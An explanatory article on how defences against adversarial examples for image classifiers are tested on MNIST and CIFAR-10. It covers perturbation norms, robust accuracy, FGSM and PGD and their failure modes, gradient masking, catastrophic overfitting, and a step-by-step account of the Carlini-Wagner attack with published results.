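# Testing defences against adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10: FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the comparison of stochastic with deterministic models

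## What a robustness test measures

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat can make a model classify it as a dog, even though a person still sees a cat. Researchers have proposed many defences, which change a model or its training to prevent such errors. They usually judge a defence by attacking it and counting the images it still classifies correctly. Two common attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single quick step, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches more slowly for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Much of the testing uses two datasets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The results are harder to interpret when the defended model's answers involve randomness.

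The models in question are neural networks that take in the pixel values of an image and compute one score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.0 for "truck" into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network answers "cat". Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the largest logit decides the label. An attacker therefore only has to make another logit larger than the correct one, for example by changing the logits to 1.5 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog".

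### The size of a change

A robustness test has to define a "slight" change to an image with a number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, scales every pixel to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and measures changes with three distances, called norms. For example, an image of four grey pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), might be changed to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5).

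- The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Here it is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Here it is 0.4.

The norms can give very different measures of the same change. Turning one pixel of a 784-pixel image from black to white gives an L0 of 1, the smallest possible for any change, and an L∞ of 1, the largest possible. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 of 784, an L∞ of 0.01 and an L2 of 0.28. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which norm best matches what people notice, and none matches it perfectly.

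### Threat models and two kinds of score

A robustness claim also needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The threat model usually limits how far the attacker can change the input by setting a norm and a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed in that norm. It usually also assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole model. The defender may still keep a small secret, much as a cryptographer publishes the algorithm and hides the key. This secret can be random values that the model draws afresh for each prediction, provided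 the attacker knows their distribution.

There are two common ways to score a defence under a given threat model. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within ε. Fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM estimate it by searching for a change within ε that causes a misclassification. Mean minimum distortion is the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification, averaged over the test images. Minimum-distortion attacks such as Carlini-Wagner estimate this average.

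The two scores come from the same underlying distances. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the relation as

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

where *d(x)* is the minimum distortion for image *x* and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack has *d* = 0. With five made-up images and the L∞ norm:

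| Image | Minimum distortion | ε = 0 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| B | 0.02 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| C | 0.05 | correct | correct | wrong |
| D | 0.11 | correct | correct | correct |
| E | 0.20 | correct | correct | correct |
| All five | mean 0.076 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

One run of a minimum-distortion attack gives robust accuracy at every budget, because we can sort the distances and move a threshold along them. Finding the distances with a fixed-budget attack takes more work, because it requires a search over budgets for each image. Running the attack on image C at 0.03 and again at 0.10, for example, shows only that its distance lies between the two.

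The mean minimum distortion also equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, so two models can have the same mean but different robust accuracy at a given ε. For example, a second model that classifies all five images correctly, with a minimum distortion of 0.076 on each, would have the same mean as the first. At ε = 0.03, its robust accuracy would be 100%, compared with 60% for the first model. At ε = 0.10, it would be 0%, compared with 40%. The ranking of real defences also changes with ε. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at budgets beyond the usual one, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in sequence. Under the L2 norm, 17 of them moved by at least five positions.

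Attack success rate and robust accuracy may not add up to 100%, because they can be calculated over different sets of images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) follows a common convention and counts attack successes only among images that the model first classified correctly. In the table above, the attack at ε = 0.03 then succeeds on one image of four, or 25%, but robust accuracy is 60% rather than 75% because it also counts image A, which the model misclassified before the attack. Leaving out image A also raises the mean distortion from 0.076 to 0.095.

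### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is defined over every allowed change to an image, but no attack tries them all. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so the number of allowed images can have nearly 3,800 digits. An attack tries perhaps a few thousand of them.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If the attack finds a misclassified image within the budget, anyone can confirm the error by running the image through the network, provided the network is deterministic. If it finds none, there may be no such image, or the search may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy and measured minimum distortion are therefore upper bounds on the true values.

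The bound from a single attack can be loose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one defended MNIST network at a budget of ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and returns to the budget after each, reduced accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps from one starting point, and to 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. With Carlini and Wagner's loss function, 40 steps of PGD from one starting point gave 94.0%. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 89.3%. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

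A test gives a tighter bound on robustness if it uses several attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. The best single attack can depend on the perturbation budget. In *SDM*, a 2026 attack paper, a Carlini-Wagner baseline fooled a defended CIFAR-10 network on 32.59% of images at the smallest L∞ budget, 4/255, slightly more than the 31.81% for a PGD variant. At 24/255, the PGD variant did slightly better, with 99.60% against 99.25% for Carlini-Wagner.

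The alternative is to prove a lower bound by showing that no change within ε alters the label. Carlini and Wagner called this sound but much harder in practice. Carlini and colleagues added that the methods available in 2019 often needed a network designed with the proof in mind, and that a proof covers only the images it was run on. Most published numbers are therefore upper bounds, though few papers say so as plainly as *DRIFT* (2025). It proposes a defence, reports 68.25% accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker unaware of that defence, and labels the result an upper bound.

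Some reported accuracies are too high to be a model's true robustness, whatever attack was used. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. A deterministic model gives that square one label, which is correct for at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set because each of the ten classes has 1,000 images. Mądry and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 for a defence it had tested only with FGSM.

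### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with each digit scaled and centred. Each image has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, divides them into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

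The customary L∞ budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues used both in 2017. Papers often write 8/255 as 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. For L2 on CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 0.5. The budgets are meant to be too small to change an image's true label. *SORA* (2026) gives this reason for using a smaller budget of 3/255 on a set of greyscale tissue images, but keeps 8/255 on CIFAR-10 because earlier work used it. The tenfold gap between the L∞ budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 has some basis in human perception. According to Carlini and colleagues, a person can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

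Undefended networks fail at distortions well below these budgets. When Carlini and Wagner targeted every wrong class and kept the one that needed the least distortion, the mean L∞ distortion was 0.13 on MNIST and 0.0092 on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 distortions were 1.36 and 0.17, even though a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many input values. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) put the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 at about a tenth of that on MNIST. They attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 being harder to classify (their networks reached 91.5% accuracy on it and 99.4% on MNIST), which makes the classifier easier to fool.

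A defence that does well on MNIST may do nothing on CIFAR-10. One of the ten detection schemes in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper flagged images whose internal representation was unlike that of the training data. It forced the attacker to make changes 85% larger on MNIST but no larger on CIFAR-10, where the detector scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases. A scheme that used random dropout did raise the required distortion on both datasets. Still, Carlini and Wagner found that defences tested only on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10 often enough that they advised against relying on MNIST alone.

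### The comparison in question

Adversarial training defends a network by attacking it while it learns. At each step, the training program perturbs the current images within ε to raise the network's loss (its penalty for wrong answers), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as minimising, over the weights θ, the average of $\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on these after normal training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. A stochastic model's output for the same input depends on random values drawn at test time. For instance, the model may switch off a random half of the neurons in a layer for every prediction, so it may label the same picture "cat" once and "dog"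 the next time. A network without such randomness is deterministic. A stochastic model can also be adversarially trained.

Papers that propose or study stochastic models often compare them in a table with deterministic models or with each other. *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) reports FGSM results at several perturbation budgets (ε) for an ordinary network and a Bayesian one, which treats its weights as uncertain. On MNIST, the Bayesian network did better at small ε but dropped sharply at larger ε. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) ranks stochastic networks on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and claims gains over the previous best method of about 10.4% under FGSM and 11.5% under PGD. In *Exploring the Back Alleys* (2019), the success rate of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 ranges from 58.2% to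 100% across eight networks, some deterministic and some stochastic. A modified attack raised the lowest rate to 94.0% but needed about 69 times the mean distortion, so success rate and distortion should be read together.

Stripped down, and with invented numbers, the table looks like this:

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under FGSM, ε = 8/255 | Mean L2 distortion under Carlini-Wagner |
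|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic baseline | 92% | 15% | 0.17 |
| Stochastic model | 90% | 42% | 0.41 |

Each entry in the two attack columns is an upper bound on a model's true accuracy under attack, so we can't conclude from the stochastic model's higher scores that it is more robust. If the best possible attack at 8/255 left the baseline with 4% accuracy and the stochastic model with 3%, the measured 15% and 42% would both still be valid bounds, even though the baseline would be slightly more robust.

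## The fast gradient sign method

The robust accuracies in that table come from FGSM, one of the fastest attacks available because it computes one gradient and takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by treating the network's loss as a linear function of the pixels. How well an FGSM result measures robustness depends largely on how accurate that approximation is.

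### The derivation

For an image *x* with correct label *y*, the loss *L(x, y)* is usually the cross-entropy, −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, which grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. The gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value: the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

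An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δ<sub>i</sub> separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. Each term in the sum is largest when δ<sub>i</sub> has the full size ε and the same sign as *g<sub>i</sub>*. The best step is therefore

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

and it raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the |*g<sub>i</sub>*|. The attack then clips any value that falls outside the valid range of 0 to 1. To aim for a particular wrong class *t*, the attacker uses the gradient of *L(x, t)* and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

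Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it a lot. This doesn't weaken the attack under an L∞ budget, but it would under an L2 budget, where the best linear step is ε*g*/‖*g*‖₂, which changes the important pixels most.

Small changes to each pixel can have a large total effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves each term by 0.001 in the same direction, so the score moves by 784 × 0.001 = 0.784. If we choose the signs of the pixel changes at random, most of their effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √784 × 0.001 = 0.028. The two perturbations look equally faint, but FGSM's has 28 times the effect. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio would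 be about 55.

For logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single weighted sum, FGSM is the best possible L∞ attack, apart from the effect of clipping. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. They argued that linearity also makes neural networks vulnerable, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train.

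### The original results

The same paper reported these results for models with ten classes. Maxout networks are built from piecewise linear units. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to its wrong answers.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
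| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget isn't comparable with today's 8/255 because it applies to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not help much against the attack. The ensemble still had an error rate of 91.1% on MNIST when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a maxout network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images, which they recomputed as the network changed. Its error under FGSM was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% without this training. Training with random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, with errors of 86.2% for random signs and 90.4% for uniform noise. The linear explanation predicts this, since random changes mostly cancel. But the 17.9% error was measured against the same attack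 used in training, and later work showed that such results can be misleading.

### Where a single step goes wrong

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to move to a corner of the allowed region in one step. If the loss curves along the way, this step can overshoot. For example, if changing a single pixel by δ adds δ − 10δ² to the loss, the slope at zero is 1, so with ε = 0.3 the linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.3. The loss instead falls by 0.6, making the image easier to classify. Steps of 0.01 would have reached the peak at δ = 0.05 and stopped there.

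The damage from curvature grows with the budget. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, attacked an undefended MNIST network with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD:

| Accuracy under | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.67% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
| PGD | 97.58% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

At a perturbation size of 0.02, FGSM's single step is about as effective as a twenty-step attack. At 0.15, FGSM leaves the network with nearly twice the accuracy that the twenty-step attack does. The gap closes again at 0.30 only because the network has almost no accuracy under either attack.

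FGSM can also fail because the gradient vanishes. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 for the correct class. If the correct logit exceeds the others by 500, the other probabilities are around 10⁻²¹⁷, which round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The whole gradient is then zero, so its sign is zero and FGSM returns the original image.

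Carlini and Wagner found this rounding problem in defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a constant (100 in their test) and drops the division afterwards. The absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average in the distilled network, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Dividing the logits by 100 again before computing the gradient removes the problem. FGSM still failed after this fix, and they could not explain why.

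### Repeating the step

The obvious remedy for curvature is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write this iterated version, the basic iterative method, as

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big\}$$

where α is the step size and Clip moves each value back to within ε of the original. For example, if a pixel started at 0.50 and now stands at 0.525, a step of 0.01 takes it to 0.535, and with ε = 0.03 the clipping returns it to 0.53.

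PGD has the same update in more general notation:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here *S* is the set of allowed changes and Π moves a point to the nearest allowed image, which for L∞ is the same clipping. The practical difference is that Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within the budget and can repeat the attack from several such points. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images, the final losses for each image were close together. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

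PGD also needs enough steps to move a distance of at least ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, which can cover a distance of 0.4. The 20 steps of 0.01 in the table above cover only 0.2, so at ε = 0.30 that attack could not reach every allowed image from its starting point. A well-run PGD attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM does, so a smaller reduction is a warning sign.

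Carlini and Wagner compared FGSM and its iterated version as targeted attacks on undefended networks. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε that worked and recorded a failure only if none did. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test images per dataset, with the mean L∞ distortion of the successful attacks in brackets.

| Target class | Dataset | FGSM | Iterated version |
|---|---|---|---|
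| Easiest | MNIST | 100% (0.22) | 100% (0.14) |
| Easiest | CIFAR-10 | 99% (0.015) | 100% (0.0078) |
| Random | MNIST | 42% (0.26) | 100% (0.19) |
| Random | CIFAR-10 | 51% (0.029) | 100% (0.014) |
| Hardest | MNIST | 0% | 100% (0.26) |
| Hardest | CIFAR-10 | 1% (0.34) | 100% (0.023) |

Raising ε can't fix FGSM's failures here because it only moves the image further along the same line (until pixels reach black or white), and that line may never enter the region that the network classifies as the target. In the easiest-target rows, which are closest to an ordinary untargeted test, FGSM almost always succeeds but needs about 1.6 times the distortion on MNIST and nearly twice on CIFAR-10.

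### Models trained on single-step attacks

These failures happen on networks that weren't designed to resist FGSM, and training on single-step attacks can make the problem far worse. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can reach a low loss on FGSM images in two ways. It can classify all the nearby images correctly, or its loss surface can bend so sharply around each training image that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless image. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes useless to the attacker but the adversarial examples still exist.

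They found the second outcome in a network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The training used a variant of FGSM that targets the least likely class. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.13 between the single-step and multi-step perturbations on an ordinary network, but 0.02 on this one. This network's gradients were also larger on average, at 0.17 compared with 0.10. The single-step attack caused more errors when it used the gradient of a different, undefended network (36.3%) than when it used the defended network's own gradient (26.6%).

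Kurakin and colleagues reported that, at ε = 8/255, training on single-step adversarial examples raised accuracy under the single-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. Under the iterated version of the same attack, the training raised accuracy only from 1.8% to 3.0%.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with standard FGSM, it classified 88.7% of FGSM images at 8/255 correctly, but only 76.6% of clean images. They call this *label leaking*. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and its changes to the image are so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from them. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took many steps. They therefore advised against testing with true-label FGSM and suggested using the model's own predicted label instead. On MNIST the effect is small. The adversarially trained network of Goodfellow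 and colleagues leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, too few to account for its fall in error to 17.9%.

When a network is trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD can suddenly fall to about zero partway through training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this *catastrophic overfitting* in *Fast is better than free*. They trained networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

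| Attack used in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Single-step training can produce real robustness, but clean accuracy doesn't show whether it has. The network with the best clean accuracy in the table has no robustness. Wong and colleagues suggest that ordinary FGSM fails because it changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A random start adds those smaller changes, but a step of 16/255 removes them by pushing every pixel's change back to the limit of ε.

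*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data, while the network remained robust to FGSM. In a second run, Pan saved the network every 100 batches and found that the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00 between two consecutive saves, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. After the collapse, a weak form of PGD also overstated the network's robustness. Measured accuracy rose to 86% under three steps of 2/255, which cannot cover a budget of 8/255.

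### What surviving FGSM shows

FGSM tests a model on only one altered version of each image. Classifying that version correctly is still decent evidence of robustness for an ordinary network at a small ε, because the loss is close to linear and stronger attacks find few additional adversarial examples. It is almost no evidence if the network was trained on single-step attacks or has saturated outputs. Stochastic models are also harder to test with FGSM because their gradients change from draw to draw.

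FGSM still appears in papers from 2026, though not always as a test of robustness. Hummel and colleagues ran it alongside PGD in a teaching study. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods of fast adversarial training, many of which train on a single-step attack. They tested the trained networks with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and another strong attack called CR, but not with FGSM.

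Their results also suggest that a few more steps are not always enough. ELLE, a method that penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 50.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three training runs, which two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce. If that is what happened, ten steps of PGD did not reveal the almost complete collapse of one run, since the PGD results varied by only 3.46 points.

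## The Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an input that causes an error, whereas FGSM looks for any change within a set size limit that does so. It has versions for the L2, L∞ and L0 norms. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing a defence against the L2 version first, because they expected any defence that stopped it to stop the other two.

### The L2 attack step by step

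Given an image *x* and a wrong class *t*, the ideal attack would solve

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that the network labels } x+\delta \text{ as } t \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Gradient descent can't work with the condition on the label directly, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty *f* that is zero or less exactly when the network answers *t*, and minimise

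$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where the constant *c* sets how much the penalty counts against the distance. Their penalty is the logit margin:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here *Z(x')<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of class *i*. With the earlier logits of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", an attacker who wants "dog" starts from a margin of 1.0. Changing the logits to 1.5 and 1.6 brings the margin to −0.1. With κ = 0 the penalty is then 0, so only the distance term is left, and minimising it moves the image back towards the original.

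The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class must lead before the penalty stops falling. With κ = 5, "dog" must lead by 5. A larger lead takes more distortion, so κ should be 0 when measuring the smallest change. A larger κ helps make examples that also fool a different network. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose roughly linearly with κ and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20.

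For an untargeted attack, *f* becomes the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, as given in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018). Carlini and Wagner instead targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the result closest to the original image, which is slower but often more accurate.

The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and searches over *w*. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays in the valid range of 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner also tried two kinds of clipping. Clipping the image after every step can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because the momentum no longer matches the clipped image. Clipping inside the loss function can leave a pixel stuck, because its gradient is zero once its value is well above 1.

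The search uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good examples but took longer. In the tests of the design, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of *c*, or 200,000 steps per image and target. In outline:

```
best ← none;  low ← 0;  high ← infinity;  c ← 0.001
repeat 20 times:
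    w ← the value that reproduces the original image x
    success ← false
    repeat 10,000 times:
        x' ← ½(tanh(w) + 1)
        if the network labels x' as t:
            success ← true
            if x' is closer to x than best:  best ← x'
        loss ← ‖x' − x‖² + c · f(x')
        w ← w after one Adam step to lower the loss
    if success:  high ← c
    otherwise:   low ← c
    if high is still infinity:  c ← 10c
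    otherwise:                  c ← (low + high) / 2
round best to real pixel values
```

The check for success assumes that the network always gives the same answer for *x'*, which is not true of a stochastic model.

### One image at three values of c

Suppose an invented image has a margin of 1 − 2*d*, where *d* is the distance moved towards the target class. The smallest successful change is then *d* = 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can run 20 steps of plain gradient descent on *d*² + *c*·max(1 − 2*d*, 0), with each step 0.1 times the gradient.

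| *c* | What happens to *d* | Closest success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Settles near 0.2, where the margin is still 0.6 | none |
| 0.6 | Passes 0.5 on the ninth step, then moves back and forth across it | 0.506 |
| 10 | Jumps to 2.0 on the first step, shrinks to below 0.5, then jumps again | 0.524 |

With *c* = 0.2, the distance term balances the penalty before the label changes. For any *c* above 0.5, the loss is lowest at *d* = 0.5, so a large *c* is harmful only because the steps are too coarse. With *c* = 10, an implementation that stopped at its first success would give a distance of 2.0, and one that returned its last point would give 1.22.

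In a real network, a large *c* also makes the early steps follow the direction that lowers *f* fastest, which may not lead to the nearest adversarial example. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with *c* below 0.1. With *c* above 1, it always succeeded, but the distortion grew. They therefore looked for the smallest *c* that worked. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance from the best *c* in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

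The best value of *c* varies from image to image. Rony and colleagues found that it ranged from about 0.0005 to 32 on MNIST, and that adversarially trained networks often needed higher values.

### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can end in a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. The attack can therefore restart from several random points that are no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far. According to Carlini and colleagues, random starts can reduce the distortion by about 10%.

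Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attack has to round its result. An L2 distortion of 0.17, the average for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, comes to about 0.8 of one brightness level if spread evenly over all 3,072 values. Because the changes are so small, rounding can undo the misclassification. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, which never failed. Their success rates are for the rounded images.

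### Why the penalty uses logits

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin by experiment. They combined seven penalties with the three ways of keeping pixels valid and ran each combination on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The table shows the mean L2 distortion they reported with random targets for four of the penalties. Where the success rate was below 100%, it is in brackets and the mean covers successful attacks only.

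| Penalty | tanh | Clipping in the loss | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below ½ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |

The attack always succeeded with cross-entropy, but its reported distortion under tanh was 25% higher than with the logit margin. With the logit margin, it made little difference whether the attack used tanh or clipped after each step.

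These figures don't match the mean of 1.76 that the same paper reports for the finished attack on MNIST with random targets. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but the figures in the comparison are probably squared distances. Under tanh, the square roots of the logit margin's figures are 1.39 for the easiest targets, 1.86 for random targets and 2.46 for the hardest, close to the finished attack's 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. If so, the gap in distance between cross-entropy and the logit margin is closer to 12% than 25%.

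Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that one value of *c* has to work for the whole search. This requires the penalty's gradient to stay about the same size, but the gradient of cross-entropy grows so much that a *c* large enough to start the search is far too large near the end. For example, an untargeted attack tries to raise the cross-entropy of the correct class. If the network gives that class a probability of 0.999999, the gradient with respect to its logit has a size of 0.000001, and it grows to 0.5 as the probability falls to 0.5. Carlini and Wagner measured a similar range, with an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

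The target's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly along the line from the original image to the adversarial one. On the first 1,000 test images of both datasets, Carlini and Wagner found a correlation above 0.9. Rony and colleagues point out that cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so it can far outweigh the distance term.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. The L0 version instead runs the L2 attack repeatedly and removes pixels from play:

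1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still allowed to change. At the start, this is all of them.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering *f*, by multiplying the change by the gradient of *f* at that pixel.
3. Return the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then keep the last success.

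Simply freezing the pixel with the smallest change gave an L0 distortion 1.5 times as high.

The L∞ norm has a gradient, but only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The norm penalises only the first, so the next step may bring them to 0.49 and 0.50, and the search goes back and forth without progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

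$$\sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0)$$

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution, until it fails. Reaching 0.013, the average for random targets on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions.

### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. Every attack in this table succeeded on every image:

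| Target class | L2, MNIST | L2, CIFAR-10 | L∞, MNIST | L∞, CIFAR-10 | L0, MNIST | L0, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Random | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.013 | 16 | 13 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.019 | 33 | 24 |

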